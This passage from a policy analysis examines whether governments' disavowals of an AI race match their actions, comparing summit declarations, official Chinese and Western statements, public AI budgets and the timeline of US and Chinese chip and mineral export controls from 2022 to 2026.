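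The broader texts are easy to sign. Every EU member state approved the Paris statement in a written procedure that opened on 5 February 2025 and closed the following evening, four days before the summit began. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) calls the statement an "NBI", a non-binding instrument. Three more countries joined the New Delhi declaration within days of the India summit, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The ministry's list has since grown to 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. The countries include Russia and Iran as well as the United States, China and the United Kingdom.

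Refusals to sign might be more informative. The best-known came in Paris, where the United Kingdom and the United States declined to sign, apparently for opposite reasons. *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that a British spokesperson told the BBC the government agreed with much of the text but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and too little on national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said it was hard to pinpoint what in the statement the government disagreed with. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington, but a trade body for British AI businesses welcomed the refusal partly because it would help them work closely with American partners.

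The American government gave no official reasons, the Law Gazette noted. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, it reportedly objected to the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity and diversity. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* quotes Vice President JD Vance's speech to the summit: "I am not here to talk about AI safety." Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. DW reported that he also warned that countries using cheap technology from authoritarian suppliers were chaining themselves to a master.

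A year later the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which mentions respect for national sovereignty but not the United Nations, and doesn't contain the words "inclusive", "diversity" or "multilateral". This fits the account from CSIS. American policy on racing had not softened in between, since the White House had published its plan to win the race. The wording of the declaration seems to have moved closer to the American position.

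RUSI also reports that several other participants in the Bletchley process refused to sign in Paris. Six of the 28 Bletchley countries are missing from the list of signatories kept by the Prime Minister of Canada: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most of these six have no obvious part in a frontier race, while France and the EU, which both wanted to compete, signed. A forecaster who treated refusal in Paris as evidence of racing would have been right about the United States but wrong, or right only by luck, about most of the others.

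### What Chinese officials have rejected

The clearest disavowals come from China. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang answered a question about AI. He said that China will not "engage in excessive international competition", according to the official summary, the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025). He also warned that disorderly competition between countries would become a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore.

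Translators disagree about the adjectives. Geopolitechs, which published an unofficial translation, has "unrestrained" where the official summary has "excessive". *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has "reckless" in place of "disorderly". MIRI compiled the memo to show that Beijing is willing to coordinate, so it had reason to prefer the stronger word. But all three versions qualify "competition" with an adjective, so competition that is not excessive, unrestrained or reckless remains acceptable. In the same answer, Ding compared regulation to a car's brakes, which a driver on a motorway must trust before accelerating, and on that analogy safety measures make faster development possible.

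Later statements were less like promises. In July 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV asked the foreign ministry about claims that China wanted to use that month's World AI Conference in Shanghai to gain dominance in the competition between major powers. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026*, Lin opposes "technological blockade" and division along ideological lines but neither confirms nor denies that China wants to lead.

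President Xi Jinping opened the conference the next day. His speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* (2026), uses cooperative language but does not explicitly disavow a race, and the words "race" and "zero-sum" appear nowhere in the full text. He rejected the idea of AI as "a solo performance by a single country" and compared it instead to a symphony that countries play together. He also urged countries to seize a "rare, historic opportunity" and called AI a fine steed that should gallop "with both speed and stability". He made several precise pledges, such as 5,000 places on AI training programmes for developing countries and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries, but all of them were promises to give something rather than to hold back.

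In August 2026, the Chinese news outlet The Paper asked Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian about a planned American letter to countries that had signed a US "AI Opportunity Statement". According to Reuters' *China urges respect for digital sovereignty in AI race* (2026), the US was preparing to tell dozens of countries that they must pick sides. Lin replied that China opposed forcing countries to pick sides and hoped that all would abandon the "zero-sum mentality" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on August 19, 2026*).

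| Date | Speaker | What the speaker rejected | A claim about China's own conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Ding Xuexiang | "Excessive" international competition | Yes |
| June 2026 | Mao Ning | AI "dominated by contest and rivalry" | No |
| 16 July 2026 | Lin Jian | Technological blockade; ideological lines | No |
| 17 July 2026 | Xi Jinping | AI as one country's "solo performance" | No |
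| 19 August 2026 | Lin Jian | Forcing countries to take sides; zero-sum thinking | No |

An AI race, as defined here, involves speeding up one's own development or slowing a rival's. Chinese officials mostly object to slowing rivals. They reject blockades, blocs and exclusion, which the United States might use against China. Only Ding addressed how hard China itself would compete, and nobody can measure what he called "excessive". A Chinese government racing as fast as it could would still object to blockades, so these statements are little evidence of whether it is doing so.

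Specialists who discussed Xi's speech for DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* read it similarly. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects Beijing to compete vigorously in AI, and regards the new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai as part of that competition. She also expects tighter domestic rules, probably including more testing before release and stricter limits on what Chinese companies may publish. Such rules would count as restraint. But Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies cautions that it is unclear why restrictions on foreign access to Chinese open models are now under discussion. The motive could be concern about the models' safety or a wish to keep Chinese know-how at home.

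### Governments that speak of a race

Western governments use the word "race" more freely. The White House plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its full title. Keir Starmer, launching Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025, said the country had to move fast "to win the global race". Britain's 2021 strategy aimed to make the country a "global AI superpower". Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the Paris summit that the AI race was far from over, though the statement the EU endorsed there doesn't mention a race. President Macron, the host, told CNN shortly before the summit that Europe was lagging and not yet in the race. Canada's government used milder language in April 2024, when it called a package of AI measures "Securing Canada's AI advantage", which implies competition but doesn't mention a race.

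A country can want both a bigger AI industry and joint research on dangerous models, so these governments are not necessarily contradicting themselves. Still, they choose their words to suit the audience. Talk of a race justifies spending and faster permits at home but would offend the other signatories at a summit.

China also writes about AI differently for domestic and foreign readers. Its 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan called AI a new focus of international competition and aimed for China to lead the world in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030. *Artificial Intelligence Issues*, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists seven papers for foreign readers published between November 2022 and September 2025, with titles about ethics, governance, capacity-building, cooperation and military risk. The ministry files them under its Department of Arms Control.

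Within six months of the United States endorsing the New Delhi declaration, its officials were drafting the letter about choosing sides. According to the question put to Lin, one official told reporters that countries "can't have it both ways". The endorsement evidently did not stop the letter, but the declaration is so loosely worded that the letter may not contradict it.

### Is the race a Western fiction?

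In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, disputes the claim that the United States and China are both racing to build AGI or superintelligence to gain lasting dominance. He found that the claim came mostly from American companies, commentators and officials, and he found little evidence that China's leaders were pursuing such a goal. Their policies put more weight on using AI throughout the economy. He considers the claim dangerous because it could come true. If Washington races because it believes Beijing is racing, Beijing may start to race in response, and each side will have an excuse to neglect safety and avoid talks.

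*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a passage that sets out the assumptions of the underlying scenario, including that AI can speed up AI research and that, past a certain point, the leader can hold or widen its lead indefinitely. He calls it plausible that AI will one day reach such a point, but he disputes that two governments are already competing to get there.

Ding's and Xi's statements fit this account, since both men spoke mainly of economic development. But citing them as support would be circular, because the question is whether such statements are reliable. Rendall and colleagues reach a similar judgement about China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the best-known advocates of an American push, does too, though less willingly. He wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the picture could change "if and when" the Communist Party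 mobilises for AGI, which implies that it had not yet done so.

Aschenbrenner draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that China could compete seriously once it mobilised, so he wants the United States to secure a decisive lead first and then offer Beijing a deal. On this view, Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence can be correct and still not matter, because intentions can change faster than a country can build data centres. The weakness of this view is that it would justify racing against any capable country, whatever that country said or did.

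Another reply is that the absence of a government programme proves little when companies are developing the AI. Chinese companies are plainly competing with American ones. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective. The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released its powerful Kimi K3 model at the same time as Xi's conference, and Samm Sacks, another contributor to the DigiChina discussion, describes the reaction among American policymakers as a firestorm.

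Much of this dispute is about what "race" means. Ó hÉigeartaigh is probably right that China had not entered a state-led race to superintelligence when he wrote. But a race can also mean competition in which each side speeds up for fear of falling behind, and the 2017 plan alone makes it hard to call that a fiction. Chinese officials can therefore truthfully deny the first kind of race while their government takes part in the second.

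### What studies of strategy texts have measured

Several research teams have sorted the contents of national strategies into categories to count and compare them. The Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, analyzed 213 documents from 54 countries by computer. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2023), in *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies*, rated each strategy high, medium or low on six attributes, such as data management, and grouped countries with similar ratings. More recently, LSE Business Review's *How countries write their AI futures* used x.Machina, an open platform for mapping AI governance that Elise Antoine and Adam Chalmers co-founded. The article found that governments combine their priorities in more varied ways than the familiar American, European and Chinese models suggest.

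*Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* lists a sample of 20 strategies from the OECD's online collection, the latest from September 2021. Two coders independently read each document and marked which of 12 objectives it contained, including economic competitiveness, national security and international collaboration, and which policy instruments, such as research funding or regulation. They then scored each pairing of an objective with an instrument from 0 to 3, giving a 1 if both merely appeared in the document and a 3 if the document explained how the instrument would serve the objective.

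To check reliability, they used Cohen's kappa, which measures how often two coders agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa, which measures agreement between coders beyond chance, was 0.78 for identifying objectives and instruments and 0.72 for the pairing scores. Both are above 0.7, the study's threshold for acceptable agreement. Two coders would get a kappa of 0.78 if, for example, they agreed on 89% of items and would have agreed on 50% by chance: (0.89 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.78.

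Economic competitiveness and scientific leadership were the most common objectives. Competitiveness also had the strongest links to policy instruments, particularly funding and new institutions, while ethical objectives often lacked matching regulation. This hints that a government's statements about competing deserve more attention than its statements about ethics.

The study cannot show whether denying a race predicts restraint. None of its 12 categories covers race language, and the whole sample predates the Bletchley summit. A promise to win a race and a hope for more exports could both count as "economic competitiveness". The pairing scores measure whether a document connects a goal with a means, not whether the government later spent the money or passed the law. The other studies also compare documents with each other.

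A more useful study would code every official statement for whether it mentions a race, whether it concerns the speaker's own government, and whether it names a limit that outsiders could check. Researchers could then check the results against budgets, export rules and safety laws, using similar governments that made no such statements for comparison. The main difficulty would be finding enough cases. Ding, Mao, Lin and Xi all speak for one government, so their five statements count as one case.

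### Who disavows a race

The United States, which leads, openly says that it is racing, while China, the closest follower, says that nobody should. The theory of reassurance would predict this, since a country that is behind gains if the leader slows down, but with so few cases the pattern is only suggestive.

But being behind isn't enough to explain it, since Britain, France and the EU are further behind than China, and their leaders talk of winning the race or joining it. One likely reason for the difference is that American policy aims to slow China rather than Europe, so the Chinese government has the most to gain from making that policy look illegitimate. Britain and France can hope to share in American technology and have less reason to object.

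Most signatories are states without frontier developers, yet they have rarely disavowed a race explicitly. Their main concern seems to be access. Fortune (2026) reports that before the New Delhi summit, many hoped it would help middle powers to shape AI and keep the benefits from going to a handful of American and Chinese companies. A country that cannot train a frontier model gives up nothing by condemning a race, and it may gain more by asking both sides for chips, models and training. These countries are also the audience for much of what China says. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, points out that officials in Washington tend to dismiss China's statements but are not the people Beijing is addressing. If so, the statements are partly offers to customers and partners, and their success depends on how many countries accept, not on whether the United States believes them.

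According to Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, Chinese decision-makers treated the safety of general-purpose models as a distant concern while their own models lagged, and began to give it more prominence as those models approached the frontier. Xi's speech in Shanghai contained his first known public reference to the risk of losing control of AI in particular. This pattern fits less well with the idea that China is only trying to slow the leader down, since its warnings should then fade as it catches up. Lu allows that the change may be opportunistic, because a government that wants to lead on AI governance has to address the concerns of others. A government can also talk about safety without disavowing a race. It would be better evidence of intent if China still disavowed a race after its models had overtaken American ones, because it would then be asking itself to slow down.

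## Public spending on AI after the summits

This comparison covers the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, the EU, South Korea, Canada and India. All eight endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, so the comparison lacks a government that has never used cooperative language. Only China has plainly disavowed an AI race since then, and it publishes no comparable total for public spending on AI. The best yearly figures come from the United States, which openly endorses racing, and South Korea, which hosted the second summit.

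Public money also arrives in stages. A leader announces a sum, a government requests it, a legislature grants it and an agency spends it. The sum can shrink at every stage, and many of the largest sums for AI have only been announced or requested.

### American research money

The US government tracks its spending on AI research through NITRD, a programme that coordinates computing research across federal agencies. An older NITRD table lists $3.12 billion for fiscal year 2023, the last before the Bletchley summit, and $2.98 billion for 2024. The summit can't have caused this fall of about 5%, because fiscal year 2024 had begun a month earlier and Congress had already agreed to cap overall spending.

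A newer count, in NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), gives $3.91 billion for 2024, so the two series do not join up. One likely reason is that the newer count includes about $0.8 billion from military agencies, while NITRD describes the older one as nondefense. The newer totals combine research whose main subject is AI with AI work inside other fields, such as robotics and data analysis:

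- 2024 (actual): 2.24 + 1.67 = $3.91 billion
- 2025 (estimated): 2.36 + 1.83 = $4.19 billion
- 2026 (requested): 1.83 + 0.99 = $2.82 billion

Forecasts based on presidents' language would have been wrong about two budget requests for AI research. The White House that published a plan for "Winning the Race" asked Congress to cut AI research funding by a third. President Biden's first request after Bletchley sought 6.5% more for AI research than the previous year's request, compared with 2.8% more for computing research as a whole, according to NITRD.

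But the White House wanted to cut all computing research by a third, from $11.6 billion to $7.8 billion. AI's share would have stayed at 36%, so the requested cut was not restraint on AI. Nearly two thirds of the AI cut would have fallen on the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation. The NIH accounted for 30% of the AI total in 2025, so a good deal of this money pays for medical research that has little to do with frontier models.

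Congress also largely rejected or softened the research cuts proposed for 2026, according to Harvard University's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026). The National Science Foundation received $8.75 billion when the White House had asked for $3.9 billion, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. The final AI total for 2026 may therefore be well above the requested $2.8 billion.

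The White House is moving money towards AI within a smaller research budget. Scientific American (2026) reported that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios promised $5 billion for AI in science, taken from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, while telling Congress that total research funding would fall in 2027. The 2027 budget request also includes $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers, according to *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding* (Buntz, 2026).

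### South Korea's increase

South Korea's government proposed spending 10.1 trillion won ($7 billion) on AI in 2026. President Lee Jae-myung said the money would help the country join the United States and China as one of the world's top three AI powers, according to eNCA's *South Korea to triple AI spending, boost defence budget*.

The size of the increase depends on which 2025 figure is used. Asia Business Daily's *AI Budget Set at 10 Trillion Won for 2026* (2025) compares the proposal with the original 2025 budget of 3.3 trillion won, a rise of 207%. But a supplementary budget had already raised the 2025 figure to about 5.7 trillion won, and the proposal is 79% above that.

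*South Korea eyes sharp boost in AI, future-tech funding* (Yoo, 2026) reports that South Korea plans to increase AI spending by a further 67% in 2027. *'AI Budget Plan' Drafted by Government* (Money Today, 2026) reports that the science ministry would get about 9.4 trillion won, or 57% of the AI budget, which implies a total of around 16.5 trillion won.

Seoul's AI spending would grow partly because the government has more to spend. The Korea Times' *AI, new growth engines, youth welfare, regions to receive big boost* (2026) points to higher tax revenue from the semiconductor boom. But the whole budget would grow by only 12.8%, while AI's share of it would rise from about 1.4% to 2%, and higher revenue doesn't explain why the government chose to favor AI.

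### Level, growth and share of GDP

Most of South Korea's AI budget is not research money, so the total isn't directly comparable to the American figures. Money Today reports that the 2027 research budget includes 4.1 trillion won for AI, up 69%, which implies about 2.4 trillion won in 2026. At the exchange rate used above, that is roughly $1.7 billion in 2026 and $2.8 billion in 2027. The two countries define AI research differently, so the comparison is still rough.

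The United States spends more public money on AI than South Korea, with $4.2 billion in 2025 against $1.7 billion in 2026. South Korea spends a much larger share of its GDP, 0.09% against 0.014%, assuming a GDP of about 2,600 trillion won for South Korea and $30 trillion for the United States. South Korea's planned increase is also larger, at 69% against an American rise of 7% in 2025.

South Korea endorsed the Paris statement and the United States refused to. Comparing their levels of spending therefore supports the claim that signatories hold back, while comparing growth or share of GDP supports the opposite. Growth is the best measure of restraint, because the level mostly reflects a country's size and share of GDP doesn't show whether a government has changed course. But growth is also the easiest to distort by choosing a convenient starting year.

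### The other six governments

China's spending matters most here and is the hardest to track. SCSP (2024), an American group that wants the United States to stay ahead of China in technology, wrote that Beijing was raising public research spending, subsidising computing power and giving companies data to train models. In January 2025, the same month Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang disavowed "excessive" competition at Davos, state-backed investors set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). Chinese cities also put money into investment funds and hand out vouchers for computing time, but no single national total includes all this spending. China has evidently kept adding public money, but outsiders can't tell whether the growth slowed after Ding spoke.

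The nearest thing to a cancelled race project was in the United Kingdom. In August 2024 a new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, including an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh, saying its predecessor had promised them without setting aside the money. In June 2025 the same government revived the Edinburgh machine with up to £750 million. The cancellation was therefore a budget decision rather than an act of restraint.

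A government's yearly budget can differ greatly from what it announced, as happened in India. In March 2024 the Indian cabinet approved an AI mission worth 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years. The first year's budget was 5.5 billion rupees, but the government later cut its spending estimate to 1.7 billion. It then budgeted 20 billion for 2025–26, nearly twelve times the revised estimate. Much of that increase is due to how little it managed to spend in the first year.

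The EU endorsed the Paris statement and, at the same summit, launched InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion. The plan includes a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI models.

| Government | Public AI research | Public computing | State investment funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $3.1bn (2023, older count); $3.9bn (2024), $4.2bn (2025), $2.8bn requested for 2026 (newer count) | $1.2bn requested for 2027 | No comparable total |
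| China | Rising, according to SCSP; no total | Subsidies; no total | National AI fund of about 60bn yuan, 2025 |
| United Kingdom | No comparable total | £1.3bn shelved in 2024; up to £750m restored in 2025 | No comparable total |
| France | No comparable total | No comparable total | No comparable total |
| EU | No comparable total | €20bn fund planned in 2025 | Part of the same plan |
| South Korea | About 2.4tn won (2026); 4.1tn proposed for 2027 | 3.9tn won proposed for 2027 | 100tn won fund planned, shared with chips and biotech |
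| Canada | No comparable total | Supercomputer promised by 2031 | No comparable total |
| India | No comparable total | Part of a five-year mission of 103.7bn rupees | Part of the same mission |

Asia Business Daily reported the South Korean fund. A fund's announced size is the amount it may invest over several years, often with private partners, so it can't meaningfully be added to a yearly budget.

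### Private pledges that governments announce

President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI on the eve of the Paris summit. Nearly all of it was to come from companies and foreign investors, including €30–50 billion from the United Arab Emirates for a data-centre campus. It is unclear how much investors have since spent. In January 2025, President Trump presented Stargate at the White House, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and others to invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure. Chatham House describes it as embodying the American strategy, but counting it as public money would make actual federal spending on AI research look negligible, because $500 billion is about 120 times what federal agencies spent on that research in 2025.

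South Korea announced a $75 billion investment in June 2025, according to Chatham House. That is more than ten times the AI budget South Korea proposed for 2026.

Such investment announcements are still some evidence of a government's intent, because a government that wanted AI to slow down would be unlikely to host them. It could also slow the projects by withholding land, permits or electricity. But the sums reflect what investors hope to earn, and a pledge may be spread over ten years or never result in construction.

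### Military AI

The Paris statement covers only civil uses of AI, so its signatories can expand their military programmes without contradicting it. The largest published request comes from the United States. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $46 billion for "sovereign AI infrastructure", mainly government-owned computing centres, $2.4 billion for classified AI work, and $500 million for projects meant to help the department "stay ahead of our adversaries". The total, $48.9 billion, is nearly twelve times the government's whole AI research budget in 2025, although the trade publication MeriTalk describes the $46 billion as a multi-year effort.

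By late November 2026, Congress had not provided this money. The department had requested it in a $350 billion package that depended on reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget bills by a simple majority. In June, Senate appropriators already doubted that such a bill would pass (Novelly 2026, *‘A terrible risk’*). In mid-November, it was unclear whether enough Republicans supported it, and some lawmakers worried about the total cost (Rainey 2026, *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*).

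A week later the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, Mike Rogers, said the $350 billion bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). Senate appropriators proposed moving nearly $69 billion of the package into the ordinary budget, but prioritised missile defence, drones and munitions. The AI programme has little other funding to rely on. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* reports that its procurement part had no funding in 2025 or 2026. If the request fails, that will not be restraint, because the administration tried to spend the money and Congress objected to the price of the whole package.

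Growth rates are especially unreliable for military AI. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request was the first to list autonomy and AI separately. According to MeriTalk, it sought $13.4 billion for them, including $9.4 billion for uncrewed and remotely operated aircraft. *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request* (Sherman, 2025) reports that the money is spread over 348 budget lines. The total includes remotely operated aircraft, which need not use AI because a person on the ground can fly them.

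For 2027, the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) lists $53.6 billion for drones and defences against them and $20.6 billion for other autonomous systems. Together these are about 5.5 times the previous year's request, though the new total may include types of equipment that the old one left out. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that funding for one small office, the Defense Autonomous Working Group, would grow 242-fold, from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, but most of that money is also counted in the 2027 total above.

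Other governments publish less. South Korea planned to raise its defence budget by 8.2% in 2026, to 66.3 trillion won, and Lee promised a shift to AI weapons (Asia Business Daily, *Emphasizing Korea’s First Budget to Usher in the AI Era*), but there is no separate total for military AI. Britain's 2025 defence review, quoted by Chatham House, commits the country to innovating "at a wartime pace". China publishes no military AI budget, so we can't make the main comparison, between the country that disavows a race and the one that endorses it.

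### Is spending on sovereign AI racing?

Governments can have good reasons other than racing to spend heavily on AI. One is to secure "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country can build or run without depending on foreign suppliers. A country whose hospitals and tax offices rely on foreign AI could lose access to it in a dispute that doesn't involve that country, or lose control of its data. Chatham House gives the example of the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American authorities compel American companies to hand over data stored abroad. It also lists growth, better public services and support for local languages as motives for sovereign AI, and judges that only the United States and China seek to dominate frontier AI.

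A government could want all these things even if nobody were racing. Nor does buying its own computers slow anyone else down.

Canada's plans mostly fit this defence. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Government of Canada, 2026) is chiefly about adoption. Only 12% of Canadian businesses used AI to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025, and the government wants 60% to use it by 2034. The strategy starts a programme of public-interest projects with $200 million for health. Canada also relies on foreign companies for much of its computing, which is a weakness whether or not there is a race. But the government also promises a "world-leading supercomputer" and warns that nations that lead in AI will shape markets, standards and the balance of power. That warning reflects a fear of falling behind, and a supercomputer bought for hospitals and small firms can also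 train large models.

South Korea's plans for 2027 fit the defence less well. According to Financial News' *Government to invest 12 trillion won in public AI* (2026), the government wants its own "frontier-level" model and would spend 3.9 trillion won on 10,000 of the most advanced processors and 800 billion on training data. It would spend 250 billion, about a nineteenth of that total, on developing public AI services. The 2026 budget proposal also included a national institute for AGI research, which critics attacked because the government had not worked out its structure or cost.

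Chatham House reports that South Korea's lead strategist defended the country's investments as a way to escape the "neo-imperialism" of the US–China technology race. The official was using criticism of the race to justify spending more on AI.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would probably not call this racing, since South Korea hopes to be third, not first. It looks like racing under the broader definition, because the government is speeding up its own development to avoid falling behind. A useful test is whether a government would still want a purchase if every other country stopped advancing its AI. Software that reads X-rays would be just as useful to a Canadian hospital in that case. But what counts as "frontier-level" changes whenever an American or Chinese company releases a better model, and South Korea then has to spend more to stay at that level. The sovereignty argument therefore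 supports spending on adoption, public services and enough computing to keep essential services running, but not on a national frontier model.

### Did softer language go with slower growth?

The available figures do not show that governments that endorsed the Paris statement restrained their AI spending more than those that refused. South Korea and India endorsed it and budgeted for large increases. The United Kingdom cut its computing plans before refusing to endorse the statement, then restored much of the money. The United States also refused, and its White House requested less funding for AI research but far more for military AI. It is unclear whether China's spending growth slowed down or sped up.

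These cases can't show that language has no effect either. Three of the eight governments changed hands during the period: the United Kingdom's in July 2024, the United States' in January 2025 and South Korea's in June 2025. A new leader brings new priorities as well as new language, and eight cases are too few to separate their effects. Large one-off purchases also distort the spending figures. The processors that South Korea wants to buy make up nearly a quarter of its planned AI budget for 2027. If it doesn't repeat the purchase in 2028, spending could fall sharply without any policy of restraint.

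Mao Ning, Lin Jian and Xi Jinping made their statements between June and August 2026, after governments had settled their budgets for that year, so the statements could not affect spending before 2027. Even if China published full accounts and had the slowest spending growth of the eight governments, that would be weak evidence, because any one of the eight has a one in eight chance of coming last by luck.

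## Chip export controls and the US–China talks

Export controls show whether a government is trying to slow a rival's AI, while budgets show whether it is speeding up its own. Export controls are also better documented, because each rule has a date and a published text. Only a few countries make chips, machines or minerals that a rival cannot easily buy elsewhere, so the evidence comes mainly from the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and China.

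### How the American controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes US export control rules. A company that wants to export a controlled item must apply to BIS for a licence. For the most advanced AI chips going to China, BIS has usually applied a presumption of denial, meaning it refuses unless the applicant gives a strong reason to approve. The rules also apply abroad, so a chip made in Taiwan can need a US licence if its maker used certain American technology.

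The first broad rule came on 7 October 2022. It covered advanced chips, computers containing them and some chipmaking equipment, according to the summary in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). To decide which chips count as advanced, BIS now relies mainly on a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each operation in bits

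Nvidia's A100 chip performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its score is 624 × 8 = 4,992, just over the limit of 4,800. The 2022 rule used much the same limit, but only for chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia therefore sold China the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange test, so the A800 needed a licence too. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 296 × 8 = 2,368. The H200, which the two governments have argued about in 2026, scores about 15,800.

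The October 2023 chip rule kept the licence requirement for all of China and closed gaps like this one, according to *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, a note from the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule aimed to limit China's ability to buy or make advanced chips "critical for military advantage". In December 2024 the bureau extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, and to more chipmaking equipment. It also put 140 organisations on its Entity List, whose members need licences for many American goods, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules*.

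Two more rules followed in President Biden's last week in office. The AI diffusion rule required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exemptions for close allies and quotas for most other countries. The second rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), covered the checks that chip factories and packaging companies make before exporting.

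### Dutch, Japanese and Chinese controls

The Netherlands and Japan matter because their companies make machines that chip factories need. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. In 2023, after American lobbying, Japan began to require licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, and the Netherlands began to require them for some of ASML's older machines. The Dutch government widened its list in September 2024 and April 2025. Neither country's rules name China, though both governments knew the rules would affect China most.

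China has its own export controls on several minerals that foreign manufacturers need and whose supply it dominates. In August 2023 it began requiring licences for gallium and germanium, which go into some chips and optical equipment. In December 2024 it banned exports of both, along with antimony, to the United States. In April 2025 it added controls on seven rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. Its broadest rules, announced in October 2025, extended to some goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths and required case-by-case review of any exports meant for advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses.

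China's October 2025 rules are awkward for a government that has spent much of 2026 criticising technological blockades. Beijing can fairly say that it was retaliating. The December 2024 ban came a day after an American rule, the April 2025 controls came two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, and the October 2025 rules came ten days after a large expansion of the Entity List. But retaliation is a normal part of a race, and China added controls in 2025 even though Vice Premier Ding had promised that January to avoid "excessive" competition.

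### The controls and the meetings in order

| Date | Event | Effect on controls |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | United States restricts advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China | Tighter |
| 23 July 2023 | Japan's licences for chipmaking equipment take effect | Tighter |
| 1 August 2023 | China's licences for gallium and germanium take effect | Tighter |
| 1 September 2023 | Dutch licences for more chipmaking machines take effect | Tighter |
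| 17 October 2023 | United States announces tighter chip rules, effective 17 November | Tighter |
| 1–2 November 2023 | **Bletchley summit** | |
| 21–22 May 2024 | **Seoul summit** | |
| 7 September 2024 | Netherlands widens its controls | Tighter |
| 16 November 2024 | **Biden and Xi meet in Lima** | |
| 2–3 December 2024 | United States adds memory chips and 140 organisations; China bans three minerals for the United States | Tighter on both sides |
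| 13–16 January 2025 | United States issues the diffusion rule and the rule on checks by chip factories | Tighter |
| 10–11 February 2025 | **Paris summit** | |
| 1–4 April 2025 | Netherlands widens its controls again; China adds seven rare earths | Tighter |
| April 2025 | United States stops sales of Nvidia's H20 to China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | United States abandons the diffusion rule | Looser |
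| July 2025 | United States says it will allow H20 sales again | Looser |
| 29 September – 9 October 2025 | United States extends the Entity List to subsidiaries; China widens its rare-earth controls | Tighter on both sides |
| 30 October 2025 | **Trump and Xi meet in Busan**; both agree to suspend those last two measures | Looser on both sides |
| December 2025 – January 2026 | United States opens the way for H200 sales to China | Looser |
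| February 2026 | **New Delhi summit** | |
| May 2026 | **Trump and Xi meet in Beijing** | |
| 24 September 2026 | **Trump and Xi meet in Washington** | |
| 16 November 2026 | United States restricts remote access to chips, effective 19 November | Tighter |
| 19 November 2026 | **Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen** | |

The United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration two weeks after the US announced tighter chip export controls on China and two weeks before those controls took effect. The US did not soften or postpone them for the summit.

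### What the loosening bought

The Trump administration loosened chip controls several times in 2025 and early 2026. None of these decisions followed from a declaration about AI, and officials gave other reasons for them.

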